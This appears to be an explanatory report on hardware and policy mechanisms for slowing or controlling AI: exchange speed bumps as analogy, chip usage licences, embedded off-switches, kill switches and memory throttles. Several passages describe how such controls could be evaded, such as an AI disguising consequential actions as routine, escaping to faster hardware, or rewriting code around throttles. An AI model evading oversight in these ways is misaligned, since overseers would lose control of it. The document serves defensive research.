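Several stock exchanges have introduced deliberate delays called speed bumps, and economists have measured the results. The Investors Exchange (IEX) in the United States introduced the first in 2013. It delays messages by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. Traders cannot shorten this delay with better software, because it is the time light takes to travel through the fibre.

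The delay addresses a problem called sniping. US shares trade on many exchanges at once, and when a price changes on one, offers on the others are briefly out of date. The fastest firms trade at the old price before anyone can correct it. The delay works because it slows snipers but not IEX's automatic updates to certain orders that follow the market price, so those orders can change before a sniper arrives.

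IEX became a full exchange in 2016 and introduced exchange trading in alphabetical order of stock symbol, which let researchers compare stocks with and without it. In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, Hu (2018) found that trading costs fell on average and that sniping appeared to decline. The evidence on whether prices absorbed new information better was mixed. In *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System*, Zhu (2022) also found that IEX's delay improved the market. But when another exchange, NYSE American, introduced a nearly identical delay in 2017, it made little difference.

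A Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, tried a different design in 2015. It delayed most orders by a random one to three milliseconds but let traders pay to skip the wait when they posted or cancelled certain offers. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that this raised trading costs across the Canadian market, widening the gap between the best buying and selling prices by 0.24 cents. Fast traders with the exemption could see a large order arrive at other exchanges and withdraw their offers on Alpha before the rest of the order got through. The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) found no evidence that the same redesign affected trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the effect of the delay harder to isolate.

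In 2023 Alpha switched to a fixed delay of one millisecond, which let traders time their orders to reach every exchange at the same time. According to the exchange's own analysis (TSX, 2023), institutional investors then traded 87% of the shares they tried to buy or sell there, up from 75%. AI agents could also plan around a fixed delay, for instance by starting slow steps early.

Equal delays may do little to stop a race for speed. In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, Khapko and Zoican (2019) put 56 students in a simulated market where only the first to reach a profitable trade got paid. Without a delay, the students spent 75% of their budget on faster connections. A delay on everyone had little effect on this spending because it didn't change who arrived first. A delay that exempted the computer on the other side of the trade reduced spending by 20%. Similarly, an equal delay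 on all AI companies would leave each with a reason to be faster than its rivals, but it would still slow AI relative to people, which is what matters for the safety argument.

The closest evidence on cascades comes from Nasdaq, which introduced a type of order that waits half a second. A study that Zhu cites found fewer "mini-crashes" afterward. But traders chose whether to use it, and half a second is too short for a person to intervene.

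### Trading halts

Exchanges also use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far and, as Slesinsky notes, give people time to think. During the US flash crash of May 2010, a Chicago exchange paused trading in its main share-index futures for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover, but one episode is not enough to tell how much of the recovery the pause caused.

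Halts can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors had a reason to sell before the next halt stopped them. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule.

For AI, a triggered slowdown has the advantage of not affecting normal work. Ma and Forzani propose one that acts inside the chip and could slow a model while people investigate. An exchange can monitor prices to decide when to halt trading, but there is no comparably simple way to measure trouble with AI. Ma and Forzani leave detection as a separate research problem, so their mechanism can only be as timely as the detector or authority that triggers it.

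### Harmful outputs that arrive late

Delaying an output does not change its quality, so if an AI designs a working weapon, the design is just as dangerous a minute later. Ma and Forzani observe that an operator whose chips are throttled could switch to a weaker model to maintain speed, which would reduce the danger. But a device that only holds back finished results gives the operator little reason to switch.

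Defenders of delay can reply that it only has to give a reviewer the chance to reject the output, which works if the reviewer can recognise the danger. A person could probably spot an unexpected bank transfer in 60 seconds, but might not find a flaw hidden in 10,000 lines of code even with a week to look. If the system is much more intelligent than the reviewer, extra time might never be enough. Leong acknowledges this possibility, noting that chimpanzees might not discover relativity even in a million years. He hopes that people are different because their intelligence is general, but his StarCraft games didn't test whether a weaker mind can supervise a stronger, slower one.

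Leong has also become more cautious about using slowness to contain AI. In *Slowed ASI* he distinguished his proposal from confining an AI to a "box", because people could watch a slow AI and intervene. In the later post he argues that slow computers alone could not control a superintelligence, because it would eventually escape to faster hardware. He now sees slowness as a way to help weaker systems supervise stronger ones.

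### Who would use the time?

If nobody checks an output while it waits, the delay only postpones any harm. A simple timer would release each result on schedule, even if nobody had reviewed it. The operator could instead hold each result until someone approved it, but people who approve thousands of routine results are likely to stop reading them carefully.

Other AI systems could do most of the checking. One of the counterarguments AI Impacts lists to its case about speed is that AI will probably accelerate the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the risks themselves. In the example with 31 tasks, a monitor that took one second per result could check all 1,800 steps each hour and refer a few to people. The delay would then need to be long enough for those people to respond, and it would not protect against problems the monitor missed.

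### When speed is the benefit

A minute's delay hardly matters for a report that an agent writes overnight, but it would make a spoken conversation or a robot useless. The delay could also make people less safe, because an AI defending a network against hackers would respond a minute late, possibly to an attacker whose AI had no delay.

Regulators could exempt such uses, but exemptions are valuable, and companies would compete for them. When the US exchange operator Cboe proposed a four-millisecond delay that didn't apply to cancelled orders, the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected it as "discriminatory", as Zhu recounts. Another approach is to delay only consequential actions, such as payments or changes to a live system, and let the AI read and draft at full speed. A timer at a network port can't distinguish these actions from routine ones, so something else has to classify them,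 and an AI might disguise a consequential action as routine.

### Competitors who stay fast

A company that slows its AI risks losing customers to one that doesn't. TSX Alpha's share of Canadian trading fell from just under 15% to about 4% in the week after its redesign, according to Chen and colleagues, and recovered to 8–9% within about three months. IEX had legal protection that a slow AI company would lack. US rules stop other exchanges from trading at prices worse than the best displayed prices, including IEX's. The SEC let IEX keep this protection despite its delay, and its staff advised that delays under one millisecond were too short to matter.

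Imposing the delay on everyone would protect careful companies from careless ones only if the rule covered all the chips that can run a competitive model. A limit on commercial services would miss anyone running a downloaded model on their own machines. In 2023 Slesinsky described models that run on a personal computer as lower in quality, but they have since improved greatly. Clark reports research finding that local models could accurately answer 88.7% of ordinary one-turn questions in 2025, up from about 23% in 2023. Such questions are much easier than the long agent tasks for which a delay matters most.

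A company could still choose to delay its own agents' riskiest actions, since preventing one accident might be worth many hours of waiting. This would be hardest in AI research, where a delay at every step could put the company weeks behind a rival. Engineers with a deadline would be tempted to work around the delay, much as the staff in Aguirre's analogy work around a slow chief executive without meaning any harm.

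## How can a chip count its work and stop when its allowance runs out?

A limit is harder to get around if the chip needs outside permission to keep working. Researchers at two US think tanks, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security, proposed such a scheme, called offline licensing, in January 2024. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into a meter that counts the chip's use, a licence that allows a certain amount of use, and a penalty when the licence runs out. "Offline" means that the chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can carry messages between the chip and the licence issuer.

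### What should the meter count?

The proposed caps are in FLOP, so the obvious choice is to count floating-point operations. Other quantities are easier to measure, but each can be misleading.

| Quantity | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | The arithmetic itself | Includes wasted operations and leaves out integer arithmetic |
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has been running | A busy chip and an idle one get the same count |
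| Data moved to and from memory | Use of weights and training data | Producing text moves far more data per operation than training does |
| Data exchanged with other chips | Work spread over many chips | Misses work that stays on one chip |
| Energy | How hard the chip is working | Newer chips do more per joule, and a climate simulation uses power too |

AI chips already count much of their work. The H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic with other chips, according to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites. But these are performance counters, which help engineers find out why a program is slow, and users can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues want secure meters that reset only under set conditions, such as when a new licence arrives.

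Researchers at Nvidia have measured how accurate the existing counters are. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, used a counter on the tensor cores, the units that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. An H100 has 132 processing units, each of which can do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle on its tensor cores. At the tensor cores' top speed of 1.83 billion cycles per second, that comes to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The counter gives the share of cycles in which the tensor cores were busy, and a correction for clock speed turns this into utilisation, the share of the chip's peak speed that it actually reached:

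utilisation = (busy cycles / all cycles) × (actual clock speed / top clock speed).

Multiplying utilisation by peak speed and by time gives an estimate of the FLOP performed.

On an H100, the estimate was off by 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points on average, depending on the number format, and was usually too high. Most of the error came from padding. Multiplying an *M* × *K* grid of numbers by a *K* × *N* grid takes 2*MNK* operations, but the chip works in tiles of fixed size and fills any incomplete tile with zeros, which it also multiplies. Padding added 2–3% to the operation count on average for large grids with convenient dimensions and could add more than 50% for small ones. Correcting for it reduced the average error to half a percentage point or less.

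An error of 3% in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. An error that size hardly matters when the cap is a round number, since nobody thinks a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10²⁷ FLOP.

Number formats are a bigger problem because the counter registers a busy cycle the same way whatever the format, but chips do more operations per cycle in less precise formats. On the newer GB200, a 4-bit format has eight times the peak speed of TF32, one of the more precise formats. If a licence allowed a fixed number of busy cycles, its owner could get more operations out of it by switching to a less precise format. A meter that counted operations would need to detect the format, and the regulator would have to decide whether a 4-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one.

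The counter also does not count operations on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. In normal use this makes little difference, because matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a language model. A developer could avoid the count by moving the matrix multiplication to the ordinary units, but they run at about a sixteenth of the speed, so the developer would need about 16,000 chips to do the work of 1,000.

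Software can also count operations, using a formula based on the model's design, but Pedersen and colleagues found large errors in these counts. In one training job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation while the hardware counters showed 26%. The formula used widths that were too large for parts of the model, which roughly tripled the count. Correcting it brought the software's figure down to 18%. The hardware figure was still higher, possibly because the counters register every tensor operation, including some that the formula leaves out. Across 608 training jobs, the correlation between the two measures was 0.53, or 0.78 after excluding the 82 jobs with known errors. None of these errors involved cheating, so a regulator that relies on companies' own reports could get badly wrong totals even from honest companies.

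### Why count clock cycles?

The most detailed licensing design for existing chips, in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024), counts clock cycles rather than operations. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use, which is simple to regulate. He aimed to turn chips on or off, which needs less precision than enforcing a FLOP cap. A chip probably has several clocks, so comparing them could reveal tampering with one.

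His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 6.3 days on an H100 running at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Under heavy load the chip slows down to stay within its power and temperature limits. In one of Nvidia's tests it averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second, and at that rate the licence would last 8.6 days.

The licence limits how much work the chip can do but doesn't measure how much it actually does. The H100 could perform 5.4 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations before the licence ran out if its tensor cores were busy in every cycle. At 20% utilisation, the average Nvidia found for training on a group of its own clusters, it would perform 1.1 × 10²⁰. A regulator enforcing a FLOP cap would have to assume the higher figure, so a company running its chips at 20% utilisation would be treated as having reached the cap after doing about a fifth of the permitted work.

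The count also has to survive a power cut, or the owner could erase it by unplugging the machine. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Flash memory can store the value, but it is too slow to update after every operation and wears out with frequent writing. The chip could instead save the count every hour and use a small store of charge to save it once more when the power fails.

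Petrie's design avoids most of this difficulty by counting down. The meter holds the remaining allowance and loses it if the power goes off, so the owner can't gain time by unplugging the chip. The chip only has to keep a record of which licences it has already used.

### A licence in firmware

A licence in Petrie's design is a small file with three entries: the number of cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and its own serial number. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. Once secure boot has confirmed that the firmware is genuine, the chip goes through these steps:

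1. It looks for a stored licence. It checks that the licence carries the chip's own ID, that its serial number is higher than that of any licence already used, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
2. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and does no computing until it gets it.
3. If a licence passes, the chip records the serial number in protected memory and then adds the allowance to the meter.
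4. The meter falls by one with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

In the third step, the chip records the serial number before it adds the allowance. If it did the reverse, an owner might be able to cut the power between the two actions and then use the same licence again.

For this design, the chip must accept only signed, up-to-date firmware, since older firmware would have no licensing in it, and must have memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie also recommends attestation, duplicate meters and tamper-evident packaging but rates them less important. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 blocks a return to older firmware. This requires protected memory, so Petrie infers that the H100 has both essential features. He could not determine how much of that memory is free.

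The amount of protected memory on a chip could determine how quickly a regulator can stop it. One kind of protected memory consists of tiny fuses, which the chip can burn but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence used up one fuse and a chip had 100 to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. A regulator that discovered a dangerous model and refused all further licences might then wait more than two weeks for the chips to stop.

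The wait would be even longer if owners had saved up licences, so Petrie proposes making each chip prove that it has used its old licences before it gets new ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a clock that keeps the actual date, so that licences can expire. The clock would need protection from anyone trying to slow it down by changing its temperature or power supply.

In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months to develop and a more robust version six months, with deployment possible within a year. Two years later, Ansari still cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no functional prototypes.

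### Thousands of switches on one chip

A firmware licence depends on a single check, so an attacker who defeats that check can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that moves the check into the circuits and repeats it thousands of times. Each "security block" controls a small but essential function, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

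Each block has an allowance of zero when the power comes on. To get more, it generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce because it can be used only once. The chip sends the nonce, usually through its owner, to an authoriser, which might be a regulator. To give permission, the authoriser signs the nonce with its private key and sends the signature back as a licence. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation the block authorises reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops authorising operations, and the chip cannot compute correctly without that authorisation.

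An old licence cannot be reused because it works only with the old nonce. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed every block's licence twice a day for five years, the chance that a given new nonce would match any earlier one would be about 10⁻²⁵. The chip stores only the public key, so it holds no secret that an attacker could steal and use to forge licences.

The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates and the random number generator fewer than 100, so a block would have just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would have about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, and would take up a similar share of its area.

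The harder work is in design and operation. Engineers would have to fit the blocks in without slowing the chip, and auditors would have to confirm that no useful computation could bypass them. A faulty block could also shut down a customer's chip.

At each renewal, a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes of nonces, at 16 bytes each, and a data centre with 100,000 such chips would need a billion signatures. The amount of data is modest for a modern network, but some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, and their owners may object to sending out anything. The nonces would also be a good place to hide stolen data, because they are random numbers and encrypted data looks random too.

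Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block on one chip in case one has a flaw. A block could avoid relying on its random number generator by numbering its licences and burning a fuse for each one. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 fuses, far more than he expects existing chips to have free, so this version would need new chips.

Another kind of block would use no cryptography. The block and the authoriser would each hold a copy of the same 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce would select 50 of them. After about 100 licences, at most half of the secret would be exposed. An eavesdropper who had recorded every exchange would then know about 25 of the 50 bits selected by the next nonce and would have to guess the rest from 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities. If the block took a second to check each attempt, trying them all would take about a year.

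### Why silence must mean "off"

A chip with an expiring licence stops unless it receives a new one, even if no one can contact it. A dead man's handle on a train works the same way, applying the brakes when the driver lets go. Letting a chip run until it receives an order to stop would be simpler, but someone with a smuggled chip could keep it in a shielded room with no internet connection, where no order would ever arrive.

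A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani 2026), takes the opposite approach with a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when a trusted outside monitor sends an order. The order is a 64-byte encrypted message. The circuit scans data on its way to the GPU's memory, picks out the message, and checks it with a secret key and a counter that rules out repeats. The circuit is invisible to the operating system and the AI model, and it has no software interface through which they could switch it off. Forzani also tried disguising the message as ordinary sentences that only a language model could decode, but statistical analysis could detect the disguised messages.

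This kill switch would add less than a millionth to the area of a GPU. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which is under a microsecond at an H100's clock speed. The switch could help an owner stop a model that had taken over the machine's software, but an owner who wanted to keep the model running could disconnect the monitor.

If a chip stops when it receives no new licence, a breakdown in the licensing system can also stop honest users' chips. A lost connection would eventually do this, and if all copies of the authoriser's key were destroyed, the chips would never run again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, spare channels such as satellite links, and backups of the key in several places. Longer licences keep chips running through longer outages but also delay a deliberate shutdown by the same amount.

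Restarts are another problem. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped almost nine times a day. Not every interruption cuts power to the chips, but any chip that lost power would restart with no allowance. Under the firmware design, its owner could load another stored licence. With security blocks, the chip would have to send new nonces and wait for signatures, which might also hold up thousands of other chips in the same run.

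Chipmakers may not want to build any of this. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that kill switches "create single points of failure". It compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for access to encrypted calls, in which researchers found serious flaws. Using thousands of blocks partly answers this objection, because no single fault on the chip unlocks it. But the authoriser's signing key would still be a single point of failure, unless several organisations had to sign together.

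### What happens at zero

O'Gara and colleagues note that the penalty could apply to one function, such as memory transfers, or to all of them, and could reduce performance instead of stopping it completely. Ansari reports that in RAND's version, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has applied the same principle more mildly by selling licences that unlock extra features of a processor.

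A chip running at 1% of its normal speed could still save its work and load a new licence, so a late renewal would do less damage than if the chip stopped suddenly. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many unlicensed chips someone has and how much computation they need.

### How many chips does a 10²⁷ FLOP run need?

Take a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and suppose it reaches 40% of that speed on average. In a day it performs

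10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

At that rate, a run at Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 29 million chip-days, or 100,000 chips working for nine and a half months. Pedersen and colleagues consider 35–50% utilisation healthy but found 20% in practice. At 20%, the same run would take 58 million chip-days.

With RAND's penalty, 100,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 1,000 licensed ones. They would need about 79 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the penalty would be enough to enforce Aguirre's cap. But they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and Scher and colleagues would ban new training above that level. A treaty with a cap that low would need a harsher penalty or a full shutdown.

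A meter on a single chip cannot show whether the chip's work was part of a giant training run. In the 10²⁷ FLOP run, each of the 100,000 chips performs 10²² FLOP. A chip that spent the same nine and a half months training small models or answering customers' questions could show the same total. If the regulator gave each chip too small an allowance for the giant run, it would also stop this ordinary work. The regulator could limit each company's total allowance instead, but a cloud provider might need 29 million chip-days for thousands of unrelated customers.

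The count would therefore have to cover work done across several chips, or licences would have to depend on what a chip is doing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions licences valid only for particular model weights or approved workloads, but leaves them to future work.

### What has been built?

Data-centre GPUs already have the necessary components: performance counters, secure boot and attestation. Nvidia already uses the counters to monitor large numbers of chips. No one has built a complete system, with a meter its owner can't reset and a licence the chip needs to run. RAND's scheme and both of Petrie's designs are still proposals. Forzani got a little further by writing the kill switch in the code from which engineers make circuits and verifying it on two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, but did not make a chip.

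The nearest thing to a usage licence on working hardware is *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), a prototype for much smaller devices. It puts a gate between a processor and an AI accelerator on an FPGA. The accelerator does one matrix multiplication per job, and a separate circuit board has to approve each job by encrypting it and giving it a sequence number. The gate holds each job until it has checked all of it, accepts only a number higher than the last, and marks the approval as used before starting the accelerator. In tests with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated ones. Each check added about ten microseconds, or about two milliseconds over the 210 jobs in one pass through the model.

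The gate does not count computation, but it could probably be adapted to do so. Each job includes the dimensions of the grids it will multiply, so the approving board could calculate the number of operations, 2*MNK*, add it to a running total, and stop approving jobs when the total reaches the cap. This would count the useful operations before the chip performed them and would exclude padding.

However, approving every multiplication in a large data centre would be a far bigger task. El-Hadedy also assumes that nobody untrusted can reset the gate or attack it physically. A reset erases the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so software that could reset the gate might load its own key. In Petrie's designs, a reset only erases the owner's remaining allowance.

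The cheapest way to start metering AI chips would be to adapt the counters that GPUs already have and add logic that stops the chip at a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, because firmware can access the counters, but suggests it for regulating cooperative companies domestically.

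## How can a chip be slowed while it runs?

A throttle could slow a chip at any moment and by an adjustable amount while it runs, whereas a licence takes effect only when its allowance runs out. The most detailed design comes from Ma, Forzani and their Princeton colleagues Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, who looked for ways to slow a language model by restricting the chip's memory system. In their simulations, small additions to the circuits made a model run up to five times slower. They did not build a chip or specify what would switch the throttle on.

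### Where a GPU keeps its data

A GPU can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from its main memory, which sits on separate chips beside the processor. To reduce the waiting, it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, smaller and faster memories on the processor itself. Each processing unit has its own L1 cache and a scratch area called shared memory, where software puts the numbers it is about to multiply. All the units share a larger L2 cache, which sits between them and main memory.

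In *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured memory delays on an H20, a chip of the same generation as the H100. Data took 31 clock cycles to arrive from the L1 cache, 276 from the nearer half of the L2 cache, 446 from the farther half, and 530 to 750 from main memory.

### Four throttles

The first throttle shrinks the L2 cache. The cache is divided into many sets, each with 16 places called ways, and each piece of data can go into any way of only one set. The throttle closes some of the ways to new data. Data already in a closed way stays readable, so the effect builds up only as the program moves on to other data.

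The second throttle makes each request to L2 wait a fixed number of cycles. The third limits how often L2 can send data back, to as few as one response every eight cycles from each of its 40 banks.

The fourth throttle acts inside the processing units. Shared memory has 32 banks that can normally all respond in the same cycle. The throttle makes groups of banks take turns, so only four respond at once at the deepest setting. Malek (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch*, developed this idea and wrote the code for its circuit.

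Chips already use similar mechanisms for other purposes. For example, some Intel processors reserve part of the cache for important programs. By Ma and Forzani's count, the cache-size throttle needs 5,120 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), the latency throttle 10,680, the response limiter 10,400 and the shared-memory throttle none. At about 25 transistors per flip-flop, the total is roughly 650,000 transistors on a chip with 54 billion.

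The figure for the latency throttle is probably too low, because it allows for only one waiting request per bank. A bank that held each request for 1,000 cycles could then accept only one every 1,000 cycles, which would slow prefill too. Each bank would need a queue to delay requests without reducing their number. Queues of 1,000 places in every bank would take about 1.3 megabytes in total, or 3% of the size of the L2 cache on Nvidia's A100, so the throttle would still add little hardware.

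All four throttles need new circuits, so they could not work on chips already in use and would take years to cover most frontier AI development.

### How much they slow a language model

Ma and Forzani modelled the A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle. Most of their tests used two matrix multiplications, one typical of prefill and one of decode, with sizes based on three open models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They cut each resource in steps to an eighth of its normal level, or raised each delay in steps to eight times its normal length.

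| Deepest setting | Prefill speed lost | Decode speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 of the L2 ways | 80% | 3% |
| 8 times the L2 latency | 3% | 80% |
| 1/8 of the L2 response rate | 66% | 19% |
| 1/8 of the shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% |
| 1/8 of the interconnect clock | 87% | 59% |
| 1/8 of the L2 clock | 70% | 30% |
| 1/8 of the main-memory clock | 60% | 68% |

The interconnect is the wiring between the processing units and L2. The summed running times of the five main operations in each model followed a similar pattern.

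An 80% loss of speed makes the same work take five times as long. A model that writes 100 tokens per second would have to run nearly twenty times slower for a person to read along, a larger slowdown than any tested.

After the deepest cut, prefill settled at its new speed within about 5,000 cycles with the shared-memory throttle, 5,000 to 7,000 with the response limiter and 80,000 with the cache-size throttle, which has to wait for old data to become useless. The paper equates 80,000 cycles with 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's speed of 1,410 MHz they take about 57 microseconds. Even the slowest throttle would therefore take effect in less time than a model usually needs to generate one token. The researchers could not measure the response time for decode in the same way, because the lost time showed up mainly at the end of the computation.

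Accel-Sim's timings are approximate. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* compared it with a real GPU in 2025 and found errors of 100% or more on 10 of 143 test programs. Wang and colleagues found an average error of 32.5% on the A800, a version of the A100 made for China, even after entering the memory sizes Nvidia publishes. Errors that large are enough to hide whether the response limiter or the shared-memory throttle slows prefill more, but they are much less likely to explain the difference between 80% and 3%.

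### Why added latency hurts decode

A GPU copes with slow memory by ordering data well in advance and working on something else until it arrives. How much data arrives per cycle depends on how much the chip can have on order at once:

bytes per cycle = bytes on order / latency in cycles.

Suppose a processing unit can have requests for 32,000 bytes pending at once, and each request takes 250 cycles. The unit receives 128 bytes per cycle. If the latency rises eightfold, to 2,000 cycles, it receives only 16 bytes per cycle. During prefill, the unit might need just 10 bytes per cycle because it uses each number many times, so it would not slow down. During decode, it can use all the data it receives, so it would run up to eight times slower.

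Larger batches make decode behave more like prefill. Take a *K* × *N* grid of weights stored in two bytes each, which the chip fetches once to process *M* tokens together, one for each of *M* users. It fetches 2*NK* bytes and performs 2*MNK* operations, so

operations per byte = 2*MNK* / 2*NK* = *M*.

The chip does one operation for each byte of weights when it serves one user, and 1,000 when it serves 1,000 users at once. Ma and Forzani varied the batch size, *M*, from 128 to 4,096 and found that added latency was the most effective throttle for small batches and the other three were more effective for large ones, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024. An operator with enough users could therefore avoid much of the slowdown from added latency by serving more of them at once, provided the chip had enough memory for all their conversations.

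Switching on several throttles together can slow a chip further. If two throttles each halve the speed and act independently, the chip should run at a quarter of its normal speed. Most of the pairs that the researchers tested slowed the chip less than this calculation would predict, because the delays from the two restrictions overlapped. But combining a smaller L2 cache with slower main memory slowed prefill by more than predicted, since data that no longer fitted in the cache had to come from the slower memory.

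Long conversations may also weaken the latency throttle. The attention step, in which a model processes earlier text, was much less sensitive to L2 latency than the matrix multiplications. Attention took little of the total time in the simulations, where conversations averaged about 2,000 tokens. But its time grows in proportion to conversation length, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of history would spend about 50 times as long on it. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, a 2025 study, confirms that the slowest step can shift as conversations lengthen.

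### Why not just lower the clock?

GPUs can already change their clock speeds, so a clock limit could work on existing chips. Ma and Forzani preferred their four throttles to a clock limit because lowering the clock speed slows most programs at once. Slowing main memory, for instance, cut the speed of both prefill and decode by more than half.

They did not test the clock of the processing units, which operators can easily lower. Lowering it has little effect on decode. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), a separate group in Germany, ran small language models on a real H200 for *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*. When they lowered this clock from 1,980 to 780 MHz, most of the models lost about 1% of their decode speed on outputs of 1,000 tokens. The processing units had already been waiting for main memory, which kept its normal speed. Prefill did slow down at the lower clock.

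Limiting the chip's power was no more effective. Cutting the limit from 700 to 280 watts changed decode speed by less than 3% in most conditions, because the chip was already using less than 300. Only large batches with long outputs reached the limit, and some of those lost up to 44% of their speed. The models had only about 4 billion parameters and left the GPU idle much of the time, so larger models might slow down more. *GreenLLM*, from 2025, found the same general pattern, with the time per token levelling off as the clock rose. A regulator who lowered the processing units' clock would therefore do little to slow an agent's writing.

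### What happens to other programs?

A throttle would be more acceptable if the chip could still do other work. Ma and Forzani tested their throttles on six sample programs from Nvidia, including scientific simulations, graphics and file conversion. The three L2 throttles slowed these programs much less than they slowed the language model. The shared-memory throttle also slowed them much less, except for one simulation that relies on shared memory too. Switching off whole processing units slowed almost everything.

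Six small samples cannot represent everything people run on GPUs. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (Pan, An and colleagues, 2026) simulated an H100, which loses some of its L2 capacity by keeping copies of the same data in both halves of the cache. This duplication made a program that analyses networks 24% slower, and an image-recognition model about a fifth slower, than with an undivided cache. Closing L2 ways would probably slow both programs too.

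The shared-memory throttle sits inside each processing unit, so on a chip that several customers share, it could slow only the units running a suspect model. The L2 throttles, as designed, affect every program on the chip.

### Can software get round it?

The throttles have no software controls, so a program cannot switch them off, but it might adapt to them. Ma and Forzani argue that adapting would help little, because the code they tested already divides its work efficiently and the throttled resource sets a physical limit. But they did not have a human or an AI try to rewrite the code for a throttled chip. Their matrix multiplications also used one fixed block size, which they chose because it works well on ordinary hardware.

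Newer chips give programmers more ways to adapt to a response limiter. On the H100, several processing units can share a single fetch from L2, which is not possible on the A100. When Pan and colleagues raised the L2 bandwidth in their simulations, code that did not share fetches ran up to 2.64 times faster, so L2 bandwidth had been limiting its speed. Code that shared each fetch among groups of eight units gained little because it already needed less bandwidth. A developer whose chip had a response limiter could recover some of the lost speed by switching to code that shares fetches.

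Widely used software also still has inefficiencies that could be removed. *Accelerating LLM Inference Throughput via Asynchronous KV Cache Prefetching* reported in 2025 that the attention code in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, almost never found its data in the L2 cache. Fetching the data into L2 ahead of time made the code faster. Prefetching would help on a chip with slow main memory, but it would not offset added L2 latency, because that delay occurs between the cache and the processing unit. Wang and colleagues made the attention step of decode 10–12% faster by placing data in the nearer half of L2.

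Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 also cuts the weight data a model moves to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. Together with larger batches, these methods could plausibly recover a good part of a fivefold slowdown. Nobody has measured how much, and an AI that writes excellent GPU code would be a harder test than any the researchers ran.

The simulations did not test training either. Training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications like those in prefill, so the cache-size and shared-memory throttles would probably slow it, while added latency probably would not. Training also involves updating the weights and exchanging data between chips, which none of the simulations covered.

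An operator can also get around the throttle without changing any code, by using more chips. If every chip runs at a fifth of its normal speed, five times as many chips can produce the same total output. Each answer would still take longer unless the operator also split the model across more chips, which would then spend time exchanging data. The throttle is therefore better suited to slowing one agent on a machine it cannot leave than to limiting a company with a large supply of chips.

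### What would trigger the throttle?

Ma and Forzani suggest two possible triggers. A circuit on the chip could detect dangerous behaviour by itself, or a trusted authority could send a signed order.

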